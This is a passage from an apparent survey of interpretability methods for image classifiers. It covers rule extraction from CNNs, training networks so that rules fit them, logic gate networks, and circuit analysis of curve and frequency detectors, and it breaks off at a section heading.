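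Researchers in the wider field have not agreed on how to test such explanations. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, analysed 273 studies that use symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. Of these, 79 extract symbolic knowledge from a network after training. This work has levelled off, while methods that build symbols into the network have grown. The reviewers found that researchers evaluate their methods in very different ways and rarely test them with people. They list measuring causal faithfulness at scale as an open problem.

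### Proving that a rule always holds

A rule that agrees with the network on test photographs may still have unseen exceptions. In safety-critical systems, people might want a proof that it has none. Wurm studied how hard it is to verify rules of the form "if the input satisfies these conditions, then the output satisfies those". For networks with ReLU units, the problem is co-NP-complete for both simple threshold rules and M-of-N rules.

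Roughly, co-NP-completeness means that a counterexample is easy to check once found, but proving that none exists is as hard as a large family of difficult problems. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do this in a reasonable time for every network.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of clauses, such as "p or q or not r", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false makes all of them true. Wurm builds a ReLU network with one input for each letter. An input above a half makes its letter at least partly true, an input below a half makes it at least partly false, and no input does both. Each clause has a unit that can reach 1 only if some part of the clause is at least partly true. The output reaches 1 only if every clause unit does. The rule "if all inputs are between 0 and 1, the output is below 1" then holds exactly when the puzzle has no solution.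 A fast way to check rules would therefore solve all such puzzles quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

Wurm's rules put conditions on a network's input, while ERIC's put them on filters. But the layers that ERIC replaces are themselves a ReLU network, which takes the last filters' activations as input. These activations are never negative, so their L1 norm is their sum, and "the norm is above the threshold" is a linear condition. Wurm's analysis therefore covers the problem of checking ERIC's rules exactly.

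This result concerns the worst case, and a particular network might be easy to check. The greater difficulty is probably that almost no rule would hold for every possible input, as a proof requires. Those inputs include static and combinations of activations that no photograph produces, and a rule that is right on 90% of photographs already fails on some ordinary images. For most purposes, testing the rule on a large random sample of photographs is more informative. If a rule has no exceptions in 1,000 random photographs, its exception rate on similar photographs is very likely below 0.3%. Such a test gives no assurance about unusual or deliberately altered images, where a proof would be most valuable.

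### What the labels contribute

Much of what makes logical rules easy to read comes from their labels. ERIC produces the rule "LW and not SG, then street", which becomes "crowd and no grass, then street" only after a person has looked at pictures and chosen the words. Replacing those words with random letters would not change any prediction. Ngan and colleagues similarly call the letters in their own rules "meaningless symbol assignments" until something connects them to parts of the image.

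On this argument, rules do not solve the main problem of interpretability, which is to connect parts of the model with things in the world. Finding out whether the symbol SG stands for grass is the same task as finding out what filter 500 responds to, because SG is filter 500. The rule may even make matters worse, because a familiar word like "grass" hides how little anyone has checked what the filter responds to.

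In the road scenes, for example, the images that activated filter 500 most strongly were mostly desert roads with patches of grass, and Townsend and colleagues labelled it "grass". Someone reading the rule "crowd and no grass, then street" would reasonably expect it not to apply to a crowd on a lawn. But the filter may not respond to lawns, in which case the rule would label the picture a street. The images that most activated another filter had no obvious common feature, and the researchers named it "TreesMisc". They suggest that it may track something people have no word for yet, but if so, the reader learns almost nothing from the label.

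One reply is that the rules' structure is useful even to a reader who doesn't know what the symbols mean. In the six rules that Townsend and colleagues print for the best program, SG is a positive condition in both desert rules and appears as "not SG" in both street rules and one of the two forest rules. A reader who didn't know what SG meant could still see that it separates deserts from the other two scenes, and could trace any decision back to a handful of filters. In the original network, the same trace would run through millions of weights.

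This reply is good for small programs but gets weaker as they grow. A patient person can try to decipher a program with 25 rules and 33 unlabelled symbols, but NeSyFOLD's rules for traffic signs have 418 conditions on about 206 filters. A logical program with a billion unlabelled symbols would be about as opaque as a neural network.

Another reply is that in many logical models people choose the variables themselves. If a programmer defines "season" by looking up the date in a calendar, the word is accurate because of how the program works. Models that people write by hand have this advantage, but rules extracted from a trained network don't, because people name the filters only after the network has learned them.

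Extracted rules are therefore only as trustworthy as the evidence for their labels. The ten images that activate a filter most strongly are weak evidence. VisionLogic blurs a region of an image to see whether the predicate turns false, which is better evidence, but it doesn't identify the feature in that region. For filter 500, a researcher could also paste grass into photographs of streets and forests. If the filter stayed inactive, "grass" would be the wrong label, even if the rule were faithful to the network.

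## Training networks so that rules fit them

ERIC and NeSyFOLD extract rules from an already trained network, whose filters pass graded values to later layers. Binarisation discards most of that grading, which partly explains why the rules' predictions differ from the network's. Researchers who can retrain the network can instead change the training so that the filters' outputs are almost true-or-false before they extract rules.

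### A few filters for each category

Kasioumis, Townsend and Inakoshi, who also developed ERIC, tried this soon afterwards in *Elite BackProp* (2021). They wanted each category to depend on a small group of filters, its elite, because an ordinary network often has several filters that respond to the same thing.

During training, the program keeps a running total *D* of how active each filter has been on photographs of each category. The *K* filters with the highest totals form the elite. Every other filter pays a penalty when it is active on a photograph of that category:

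$$R = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} w_{j,c_i}\,A_{ij}, \qquad w_{j,c} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if filter } j \text{ is in the elite of } c\\ D_{j,c}/D_{K,c} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *A* is the average activation of filter *j* on photograph *i*, *c* is the photograph's category and the denominator is the lowest total in the elite. Suppose *K* is 2 and four filters have totals of 100, 80, 60 and 8 for "forest road". The first two are in the elite and have no penalty. The penalty is 0.75 times the activation for the third filter and 0.1 times the activation for the fourth. Training therefore pushes hardest to reduce the activations of filters ranked just below the elite. A filter can belong to several elites, so one tree filter can be in those for forest roads, highways and streets.

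Kasioumis and colleagues trained VGG16 networks with and without the penalty, on three road scenes and on six kinds of animal, and fitted a decision tree to the last convolutional layer:

| Categories | Training | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy | Fidelity | Filters in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 road scenes | Ordinary | 87.5% | 79.0% | 82.4% | 44 |
| 3 road scenes | Elite BackProp | 89.5% | 84.5% | 89.9% | 12 |
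| 6 animals | Ordinary | 86.5% | 57.2% | 57.7% | 54 |
| 6 animals | Elite BackProp | 89.2% | 71.5% | 72.7% | 26 |

Sparse activations in general may account for most of the rules' fidelity on the animal images, since a simpler method that keeps only a layer's largest activations reached 71.2%. But that method's rules needed 48 filters, so the clearer advantage of Elite BackProp is that its rules use fewer filters. Sawant and Krejčí consider the size of a rule set a key factor in whether people can understand it.

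Kasioumis and colleagues point out that the network could reduce the penalty without changing its behaviour, by shrinking the penalised activations and enlarging the weights applied to them. They recommend limiting those weights, although this made no significant difference in preliminary tests.

### Training activations towards 0 or 1

Elite BackProp reduces the number of filters that need binarising, but the activations of the remaining filters still take a range of values. In *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025) train the activations towards 0 or 1.

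They first assign *K* filters to each category. For photograph *n* and filter *j*, the target *t* is 1 if the filter is assigned to the photograph's category and 0 otherwise. The program then takes the norm of the filter's channel, subtracts NeSyFOLD's threshold *θ* and passes the result through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s_{nj} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\lVert f_{nj}\rVert_2-\theta_j)}}$$

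$$L_{\text{sparsity}} = -\frac{1}{NF}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{F}\Big[t_{nj}\log s_{nj} + (1-t_{nj})\log(1-s_{nj})\Big]$$

The sums run over *N* photographs and *F* filters. The total loss is the usual classification error plus five times this term.

The filter from the earlier example has a threshold of about 4.6, and its norm on the street photograph was 4.8. The sigmoid gives 0.55, which rounds to "active" although the norm is barely above the threshold. If the filter is assigned to forests, its target on this street is 0 and it contributes −log(0.45), or 0.80, to the sum. If training lowers the norm to 1.6, the sigmoid gives 0.05 and the contribution falls to 0.05. Rounding then changes the value by 0.05 instead of 0.45, so a rule built on the rounded value loses much less information.

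Subtracting the threshold is essential because a norm is never negative. Without the subtraction, the sigmoid could not go below 0.5 and no filter could be properly off. When Padalkar and colleagues left the threshold out, the rules for ten types of room were right 8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

They also tried several ways to choose the filters. Choosing the filters most active after 50 rounds of ordinary training worked worst. Choosing the most active filters in the pretrained network worked much better, and choosing at random worked best on average. They suggest that ordinary training is a poor guide to which filters suit the new loss.

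### More categories, bigger gaps

The tests used VGG16 networks pretrained on ImageNet, with scenes from Places and 43 types of German traffic sign. The table compares the rules from random assignment with those from NeSyFOLD combined with Elite BackProp, averaged over five runs. The network in the second column was trained with the new loss.

| Categories | Network's accuracy | Rules' accuracy, Elite BackProp | Rules' accuracy, new loss | Conditions, Elite BackProp | Conditions, new loss | Fidelity, new loss |
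|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms | 97% | 92% | 98% | 12 | 5 | 98% |
| 3 rooms | 94% | 86% | 95% | 16 | 7 | 95% |
| 5 rooms | 85% | 67% | 75% | 30 | 8 | 75% |
| 10 rooms | 69% | 44% | 61% | 65 | 29 | 63% |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 85% | 95% | 99 | 43 | 95% |
| Average, including two sets of road scenes | 90% | 78% | 87% | 36 | 17 | 87% |

The rules became 9 points more accurate on average, and the rule sets shrank by 53%. The rules are on average 3 points less accurate than the network, but this average understates the gap on datasets with more categories. The rules were slightly more accurate than the network on all four datasets with two or three categories, but 10 points less accurate for five rooms and 8 points less accurate for ten. Choosing filters by their pretrained activity narrowed both gaps to 6 points but made the rules longer.

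Fidelity falls faster than accuracy. With ten rooms, the rules are only 8 points less accurate than the network, but they give a different label from the network's on 37% of photographs. That is much better than Elite BackProp's 51%, but someone using the rules to explain a single decision would still often be explaining a label the network didn't give.

### A decision tree on top of an unchanged network

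Another approach keeps the filters unchanged and makes the rules more flexible. *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees* (Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán, 2025) replaces the fully connected layers of an already trained network with a decision tree. Each decision in the tree depends on a weighted sum of activations, such as whether 0.4 × *a* − 0.6 × *b* + 0.1 is at least 0, so the activations don't need to be binarised first. A penalty on the weights drives most of them to zero.

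They tested this on LeNet-5, a small network, trained on pictures of clothing in ten categories. Its last convolutional layer outputs 400 activations. The best tree has 11 questions and 1,298 non-zero weights, compared with 59,134 in the layers it replaces. Its test error is 11.7%, about one percentage point higher than the network's. The best conventional tree, whose questions each test one activation, had 5,567 nodes and an error of 23.4%. Much of the accuracy lost by single-filter rules therefore seems to be due to the form of the rules.

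The tree describes exactly how the combined model gets from the last activations to a label. It only approximates the original network's top layers, and Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán checked this approximation by intervening. In one check, they kept only the activations that a question in the tree uses, set the rest to zero and ran the original top layers, which could then recognise only certain categories. They also studied a picture of a bag that both models labelled as a shoe. The question that separates bags from shoes depends on the top left of the picture, where most bags have a corner and shoes have a gap. After they drew in the missing corner, both models labelled the picture as a bag.

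The tree's questions are hard to put into words. The one that separates bags from sneakers uses 32 activations, and the one that separates coats from shirts uses 193. The convolutional layers also remain unexplained. Researchers can't train them together with the tree, because a small change to a filter usually doesn't change the tree's answer, which leaves no gradient to follow.

### A sparse concept layer for transformers

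Vision transformers don't have filters that each scan for a local pattern, so they have no obvious set of units to binarise. Padalkar and Gupta (2025) add such a set in *Symbolic Rule Extraction from Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*. They replace the final classifying layer with 128 sigmoid units, a design they borrow from sparse autoencoders.

Training applies three penalties to the outputs of these units. The first encourages similar outputs for photographs of the same category and different outputs for photographs of different categories. The second discourages outputs near 0.5, and the third pushes most outputs towards zero. Nobody assigns units to categories in advance. After training, the program rounds the outputs and learns rules from them with the same algorithm that NeSyFOLD uses.

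On the same seven sets of categories, the rules had about 12 conditions and were right 98% of the time on average, compared with 93% for an ordinary transformer. They scored 94% against the transformer's 76% on ten room categories, and 98% against 99% on traffic signs. The rules themselves can't explain the 18-point gain on rooms, because they receive only 128 true-or-false values from the transformer. The gain presumably comes from the new training. A fairer comparison would be with a transformer trained the same way but given an ordinary classifier.

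The rules are again an exact account of the last step, and rounding costs little. The names are the weak point. Three rules sort bedrooms, bathrooms and kitchens with 99% accuracy:

1. If unit 106 is active, bedroom.
2. Otherwise, if unit 43 is inactive, bathroom.
3. Otherwise, if unit 105 is active, kitchen.

Unit 106 consistently responds to beds. Padalkar and Gupta acknowledge that units 43 and 105 respond to mixtures with no clear concept, although the automatic labels for the two rules list things like refrigerators and trays.

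### Units that are formulas from the start

The most radical option is to build a network in which every unit is a logical operation. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) uses a logic in which truth ranges from 0 to 1. "*x* and *y*" is max(0, *x* + *y* − 1), "*x* or *y*" is min(1, *x* + *y*) and "not *x*" is 1 − *x*. A unit that adds its two inputs, subtracts 1 and clips the result to between 0 and 1 computes "and" exactly. Inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7, and two inputs of 0.5 give 0.

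A unit matches a single logical connective only if every weight is −1, 0 or 1 and the bias is a suitable whole number. Ordinary training produces fractional weights, so Leandro compares three ways to push them to whole numbers. If a unit still doesn't match a single connective, a search finds the closest formula as an approximation.

The results so far are modest and come from six small tables of data, with no images and only two possible answers per task. Only one run produced a formula with no approximation, "not (body shape or jacket colour)", for a standard logic puzzle. The formula was right on 97.2% of test cases, but the same method averaged 71% over ten runs on that puzzle. Another formula predicts heart disease from five of 22 measurements and was right for 85% of 61 patients. On that task, each of the three methods averaged between 57% and 61%, and answering "healthy" for everyone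 would score 61%.

Logic gate networks apply a similar idea to images. Each unit reads two bits and computes one of the 16 possible functions of two bits, such as AND or OR. During training, each unit uses a weighted mixture of all 16 functions, and afterwards it keeps only the one with the largest weight (*From MNIST to ImageNet*, 2025). For example, a unit that is 70% AND and 30% OR outputs 0.3 for the inputs 1 and 0 during training, but 0 in the finished circuit. The finished circuit is exact, but it can behave differently from the trained network, and it needs binarised input.

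Logic gate networks can also be very large. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) cites one that reaches 85% on CIFAR-10 with just under 29 million gates. In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) built small trees of gates that slide over the image like filters, and found that accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off as they added more trees. The trees were becoming near-copies of one another, which is the redundancy that Elite BackProp tries to remove from ordinary filters. Sending each image to only one group of trees improved accuracy, but a reader then also has to follow the circuit that chooses the group.

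Anyone can check any gate in such a network by hand, and the inputs have a clear meaning because each is a bit taken from the image. But nobody knows what the millions of gates between the input and the output stand for. An exact formula is evidently readable only when it is short.

### Rules for a different network

The main objection to training a network to fit rules is that it produces a different network. Suppose a hospital wants to know why its classifier misjudged a mole last year. If the classifier relied on a filter that detects rulers, retraining it with the sparsity loss might remove that filter, and the new network's rules would then not explain the error.

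Similar accuracy doesn't show that the retrained network behaves like the original, because the two could make their mistakes on different photographs. The fidelity figures for Elite BackProp and the sparsity loss don't show it either, because they compare the rules with the retrained network. Measuring how often the two networks agree would help, but they could still reach the same labels for different reasons. Rules extracted after training are better for explaining an existing network, as is a tree of the kind described above, which leaves its filters unchanged.

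The objection is much weaker for a system that nobody has deployed yet. The hospital could use the retrained network with its rules in place of the upper layers, so that the rules determine the diagnosis. Fidelity then no longer matters, and the question becomes how much accuracy the hospital gives up. Leandro cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that are interpretable by design, because a separate explanation of an opaque model can be wrong without anyone noticing.

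Using the rules to make the decision also removes the problem with the street classifier, where a rule based on filter A had perfect fidelity although the network relied on B. A decision made by a rule that includes A then depends on A, and silencing A changes the label exactly as the rules imply.

This reply holds only for the top of the model, because the convolutional layers below the rules are as opaque as before. Rudin's argument, applied strictly, would also rule out these hybrids.

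### Binary filters and meaningful ones

Training a filter to be binary doesn't stop it from being polysemantic, as units 43 and 105 in the transformer show.

The sparsity loss may even favour uninformative filters that detect the category instead of anything in the room, because its target is 1 for every photograph of a bathroom, including those that show no toilet or sink. A reader would then learn little more from the rule "if filter 145 is active, then bathroom" than that the network classifies the photograph as a bathroom. The rule sets for 43 traffic signs are consistent with this. The sparsity loss produced 43 conditions, and the concept layer produced 43 rules using about 44 units. The rules are probably this short partly because the network now does the reasoning before the rules are applied.

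When Padalkar and colleagues trained with the sparsity loss alone, without the classification error, the rules were still 79% accurate on average. They found this remarkable, but the loss uses targets that depend on each photograph's category and therefore already contain the labels. They also show that the top filters respond to sensible things, such as toilets and sinks for bathrooms and beds for bedrooms. This is encouraging, but the evidence is three photographs per filter, and a filter that only detected bathrooms would probably be most active on toilets and sinks too.

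Elite BackProp puts less pressure on filters to become category detectors, because it never requires an elite filter to be active. Kasioumis and colleagues show one filter that responded to trees, roads and cyclists before training and only to trees afterwards, and another that went from responding to traffic signs and trees to responding only to traffic signs. They chose these two examples from 512 filters. Using Network Dissection to score every filter against labelled regions, before and after training, would show whether the two are typical.

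## Tracing an algorithm through the weights

Circuit analysis tries to read a trained network's algorithm from its weights, without changing the network. Olah and colleagues define a circuit as a set of features (single units or directions) and the weights that connect them in the original network. Once a researcher knows what the units in two neighbouring layers respond to, the weights between them should start to make sense. *Visualizing Weights* compares this work to reverse engineering a compiled program, with the weights as the machine instructions.

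A good circuit would be readable, because each unit has a description, and causal, because it uses the network's own weights and not a substitute. It is also falsifiable. Olah and colleagues point out that someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when the weights are edited. In exchange, they accept that a claim about a circuit covers only a tiny part of the network.

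The goal of recovering the algorithm a network has learned is older than the field's current name. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) see a forerunner in work from the 1990s on recurrent networks, which process sequences. That work extracted the networks' workings as finite state automata, simple machines that step between a fixed set of states.

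### A curve unit by hand

Suppose a unit covers three places side by side. At each place, three line detectors in the layer below measure how strongly a line rises, runs level or falls there, on a scale from 0 to 1. An arch rises on the left, is level in the middle and falls on the right, so a unit that detects arches could have these weights:

| Place | Rising line | Level line | Falling line |
|---|---|---|---|
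| Left | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Middle | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Right | −1 | −1 | 1 |

An arch activates the three matching detectors and scores 3. A level line through all three places matches only in the middle, so it scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. An upside-down arch also scores −1.

A unit with only the three positive weights and a bias of −2 would reject the straight line too. The negative weights matter for busier images such as cross-hatching, which has lines at every angle in every place and so activates all nine detectors. Without the negative weights, cross-hatching would score as high as the arch, but with them it scores −3.

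### Ten units that detect curves

In InceptionV1, ten units in the layer mixed3b respond to curved lines and edges with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at a different angle. Olah and colleagues chose curves as a middle case between edges, which nearly everyone agrees networks detect, and things like ears or cars, which many researchers doubt they detect.

Feature visualisation reliably produces curves for these units. Photographs that activate a unit strongly contain curves at the expected angle, and those that activate it moderately contain flatter curves or ones at a slightly wrong angle. Photographs alone could still mislead, because many of the images that most activate one unit, number 379, are of clocks. So the researchers drew curves with different angles, curvatures and backgrounds. Each unit responded only near its own angle, and did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp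 corners. When the researchers rotated photographs that activated one unit, the activation of the unit for the next angle rose as the first unit's activation faded.

One of the researchers then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated unit 379. His labels ("curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" and "opposing curve") matched different levels of activation well. But the unit is active in only about 11% of cases, and mostly weakly. When the researchers weighted each level of activation by how much it adds to the unit's average, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55%. They attributed the rest to labelling errors and noise, and on a closer look they found faint curves in many of the images labelled "unrelated". That is plausible, but the explanation of much of the unit's activity still depends on the researchers' judgement.

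The drawn curves also revealed a weakness in the units. Barely visible changes in angle or curvature could move a unit's activation by several standard deviations.

### Reading the weights

The curve units get most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in mixed3a, the layer below. A 5×5 grid of weights connects each earlier unit to each curve unit. When an earlier unit and a curve unit respond to curves at the same angle, the positive weights form a curve of that shape, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The curve unit therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. Earlier units for the opposite angle have negative weights all along the curve, like the −1s in the arch example.

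When the angles of the two curves differ slightly, the positive weights are often larger on the side where the curves line up better. The whole pattern rotates with the later unit's angle, so a reader who understands one of the ten units mostly understands the other nine.

The weights in earlier and later layers can be read the same way. Edge detectors in the first layers combine into detectors for short lines, then for longer lines and simple curves. In the layers above mixed3b, the curve units feed units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, all of which contain curves.

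This account has two gaps. First, InceptionV1 reduces the number of mixed3a channels with a 1×1 convolution before it applies the 5×5 filters. The researchers multiply the two sets of weights together to get one readable grid, which ignores the ReLU in between. Second, they say they don't understand the role of many smaller weights, although they saw no sign that the curve units respond to anything besides curves. Small weights can matter when there are enough of them, as in the hidden layers that Odense and d'Avila Garcez struggled to turn into rules.

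### Rebuilding the units from scratch

The most unusual test was to rebuild the curve detectors without copying their weights. Olah's slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describe a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers, following the researchers' account of how the network combines lines into curves. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) showed drawn curves to the original and hand-written units, and the two sets had similar activations across a range of radii and angles.

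Unlike a picture of a filter, this account can be tested by running a network built from it. The test is demanding because the hand-written network has about 50,000 weights, and the rebuilt units would not have worked if the account had left out something essential.

The hand-written copy doesn't prove that InceptionV1 uses the same algorithm, because two different programs can give the same output. The evidence that it does comes from the original weights, which have the same arrangement. Unlike InceptionV1's units, the hand-written ones do not tolerate changes in colour and texture. This tolerance matters little for drawn curves but is needed for photographs, so the researchers had better explained how the units find a clean curve than how they find one in a real scene.

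A circuit drawn between single units also leaves out features that the layer represents across several units, such as the extra curve angles found with sparse autoencoders.

### Circuits nobody had guessed

*High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) suggests that circuit analysis is not limited to features that researchers already expected to find, such as curves. It describes fifteen units in mixed3a that respond when one side of their receptive field has fine detail and the other side is smooth. Photographs that activate them typically show something sharp, such as the latticework of a microphone, against a blurred background. The units also respond to the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, so they don't only detect the edges of objects.

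Such a unit could arise in at least two ways. It could combine earlier units that detect fine or smooth texture in any direction, with the two kinds on opposite sides, or it could add up earlier units that already have a direction. The weights are more consistent with the first explanation. The strongest inputs fall into two groups, one for fine texture and one for smooth, and the same groups feed the whole family. Only their arrangement in space changes from unit to unit.

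To check that the groups are real, the researchers approximated the weights as a sum of two simple parts:

$$W_{p,j} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{2} S_{p,k}\, C_{k,j}, \qquad C_{k,j}\ge 0$$

Here *W* is the weight at position *p* from channel *j* in the earlier layer. *C* measures how much each channel belongs to group *k*, and *S* shows where in the grid that group excites or inhibits the unit. On test images with a single frequency, one group responded to high frequencies and the other to low ones, and the direction of the pattern had little effect on either.

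The weights could look like a sum of a few parts only because InceptionV1 passes its channels through a narrow 1×1 layer at this point, but the researchers found similar groups in networks without that layer. They also found the same kind of unit in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a ResNet, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the network. In the next layer of InceptionV1, eight of the twenty units with the strongest connections to the family detect boundaries, and these often respond regardless of which side is more detailed.

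Algorithms in higher layers have been harder to trace, but there are examples. Olah and colleagues traced two mirrored pathways through several layers of InceptionV1, one for dogs' heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The two pathways inhibit each other, and a later set of units responds to both. Olah and colleagues were surprised that the network had learned to keep the two cases apart, because it could have looked for eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. If this account is right, damaging one pathway should impair recognition only of heads facing that way. When Olah removed a unit for a right-facing head and neck, the network misclassified animals facing right.

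### Recognising the same thing at different sizes

In *Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18*, Longon (2025) suspected that a ResNet uses its shortcuts to recognise things at different sizes. If a channel responds to small wheels at a block's input and to large wheels in the block's own output, the sum of the two responds to both sizes.

Longon made pictures of each channel before and after the addition and set two conditions. First, enlarging the input's picture twofold had to raise the response of the block's own output. Second, the summed channel's responses to the two pictures had to be within a factor of 1.5 of each other. In two of the middle blocks, 23 of 128 channels and 46 of 256 met both conditions, or 18% in each case. Other blocks had few or none.

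He then replaced the activations of the passing channels with their averages and measured accuracy on ImageNet photographs zoomed in by 10% to 50%. For comparison, he did the same to random sets of other channels. Replacing the passing channels' activations did disproportionately more damage on zoomed photographs than on ordinary ones. The effect was small, but it appeared at every zoom level and in both blocks. For one block, the comparison was strict because every random set he used did more damage on ordinary photographs than the passing channels did. He had to relax this condition for the other block.

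This is decent evidence that the channels help with changes of size, but it is weaker than the evidence for curves. Longon selected the channels using only synthesised pictures, whose limits are well known, and did not trace the weights. He notes that if the input and the output hold two sizes of one feature, the weights that build them should be scaled copies of each other, which could be checked.

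### Letting a program find the circuit

In 2020 Olah estimated that his group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers. He also wrote that no one understood any non-trivial network. Studying the ten curve units alone took months, though the researchers had expected it to take a week. Most later work therefore automates the search, which requires a set of images that share something, a score for each unit or connection, and a cut-off.

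Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, start from one photograph. They take the channels whose activation on it is in the top 1% of all images and trace each one forward through the network. To decide which channels in the next layer belong to the circuit, they silence the current channel and measure how much each later activation *a* falls:

$$S_t = \frac{\max(0,\; a_t - a_t^{\text{silenced}})}{\sum_{u}\max(0,\; a_u - a_u^{\text{silenced}})}$$

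If silencing a channel lowers two later channels by 6 and 3 and raises another by 1, their scores are 0.67, 0.33 and 0. The method keeps a later channel if its score is unusually high and it shares enough of its top dataset examples with the silenced channel, so that the connection carries one recognisable theme. It then repeats the process from each channel it has added. For a photograph of a scoreboard, it found 17 circuits in ResNet-50, including one each for the sky, flags and clocks.

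Silencing all the channels in these circuits lowered the correct category's score in ResNet-50 from 17.17 to 6.41, averaged over 100 photographs. Silencing the same number of random channels lowered it to 15.66, and the same number from outside the circuits to 16.12. The gap was smaller in MobileNetV3, a compact network, where the score fell from 17.34 to 12.95 with the circuits silenced and to 15.01 with random channels silenced. The circuits contain channels that matter, but that is partly because the search starts from very active channels, and silencing those would probably lower the score more than silencing random ones. A better comparison would silence equally active channels that the method had rejected.

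The scores also leave out much of the algorithm. In the arch example, this method would find the three matching line detectors but none of the six with negative weights. Those six are inactive on a clean arch. If clutter activates one of them, silencing it raises the arch unit's activation, and the formula counts a rise as zero. A reader couldn't tell from the resulting circuit why cross-hatching doesn't activate the unit. The requirement for shared examples could also cause problems, because a unit that builds something new from its inputs may respond most strongly to quite different photographs than they do.

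Kwon and colleagues also asked 33 people to rate the circuits' relevance to the photograph. The average was 3.65 out of 5, and more than 90% found the connections appropriate. These responses show whether the circuits look sensible to people. The auditing example is more useful. ResNet-50 had labelled a photograph of a schipperke, a small black dog, as a soccer ball. Silencing a circuit that responded to soccer balls raised the score for the correct breed, so a user could see which part of the network had caused the error.

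### Circuits that depend on the photographs

If a program finds a circuit for crocodiles from one set of photographs, a slightly different set may give a different circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, treat this as a sign that the search has fitted the photographs and not the concept. Their remedy is a vote, which works with any method of finding circuits:

1. Make 1,000 random subsets of the photographs, leaving out each photograph with a probability of 60%.
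2. Find a circuit from each subset.
3. Keep a channel if it appears in more than 95% of the circuits, reject it if it is missing from more than 95%, and otherwise abstain, which also leaves it out.

The vote comes with a guarantee. Suppose a channel appears in more than 95% of the circuits and someone then swaps one photograph for another. In 60% of the subsets that photograph is left out anyway, and the circuit is the same as before. The swap can therefore change at most 40% of the circuits, and the channel still appears in more than 55%. In general, with a probability *p* of leaving a photograph out and a voting threshold *τ*, the guarantee covers this many edits:

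$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

With the usual settings for images, *r* is 1. To cover five edits at the same threshold, *p* must be about 0.89, so each search would use only about 11% of the photographs.

The guarantee is also a little weaker than Anani and colleagues' claim that the circuit provably stays the same, because their argument shows only that a channel keeps a majority. A channel whose share fell from 96% to 56% would still have a majority but would fail the 95% test if someone repeated the procedure on the edited photographs.

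For 100 ImageNet categories in ResNet-101, Anani and colleagues set every channel outside a category's circuit to zero and measured accuracy on photographs of that category. Certified circuits reached 95% accuracy with 34% of the channels, compared with 83% accuracy and 70% of the channels for circuits from the ordinary method. The certified circuits also changed less when the researchers repeated the search on other collections of images, except for one collection on which both methods varied a lot. For digital watches, the kept channels respond to watch faces and dials, while many of those that the vote dropped respond to hands and wrists.

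The full network, however, gets only 78% of the same photographs right, so the circuit is better at its category than the network it is meant to explain. On ImageNet-A, a set of unusually hard photographs, the network scores 7% and the circuits 94%. A subnetwork that succeeds on nearly all the photographs that the network gets wrong can't be a faithful account of how the network handles them. The measure also covers only photographs of the right category, so a circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%.

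Dropping the wrists has a drawback as well as a benefit, for the same reason. If ResNet-101 does use wrists to recognise watches, an auditor would want to know, but the certified circuit wouldn't show it. Stability across photographs shows that a channel is consistently associated with the category, but not that the network relies on it.

### Tracing connections instead of units

A polysemantic unit can take part in several circuits, so keeping the whole unit mixes them together. Keeping individual connections, or edges, avoids this. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to vision transformers, where each component adds its output to a running total that later components take as input.

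For each category they use 128 photographs that the network labels correctly, each paired with a copy in which another program has removed the object and filled in the background. They go through the connections one by one, replacing the values each carries with those it carried for the copy, and permanently remove the connection if the category's score hardly changes. On a standard transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections kept nearly all of the accuracy. They were about ten times sparser than equally accurate circuits from the best gradient-based method. The method is slow because the program has to test each connection at least once.

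Filling in the background avoids the unnatural activations that zeroing can cause, but it also limits what the circuit can contain. The background is the same in both versions, so a connection that carries only background makes no difference and the program drops it. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, its circuit for boats would leave out the water.

Searches on different photographs of the same category gave circuits with an intersection over union of 0.6 to 0.8. At 0.6, two circuits of 100 connections share 75. Anani and colleagues would treat this variation as something to remove. Żukowska and colleagues think it reflects real redundancy in the network, with several partly overlapping routes to the same answer, and suggest that a search should produce a range of plausible circuits. Both could be right about different connections. Two filters that do the same job would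 produce this kind of variation, and a vote would drop both if each appeared in about half of the searches.

The best evidence that these circuits are causal comes from intervening on them. CLIP models can mislabel a photograph when someone adds a misleading word to it. Żukowska and colleagues found the circuits that carry this effect and removed the matching direction from the activations along them. For large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary photographs fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Intervening on random circuits of the same size did not have this effect.

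### A small part of a network can still be unreadable

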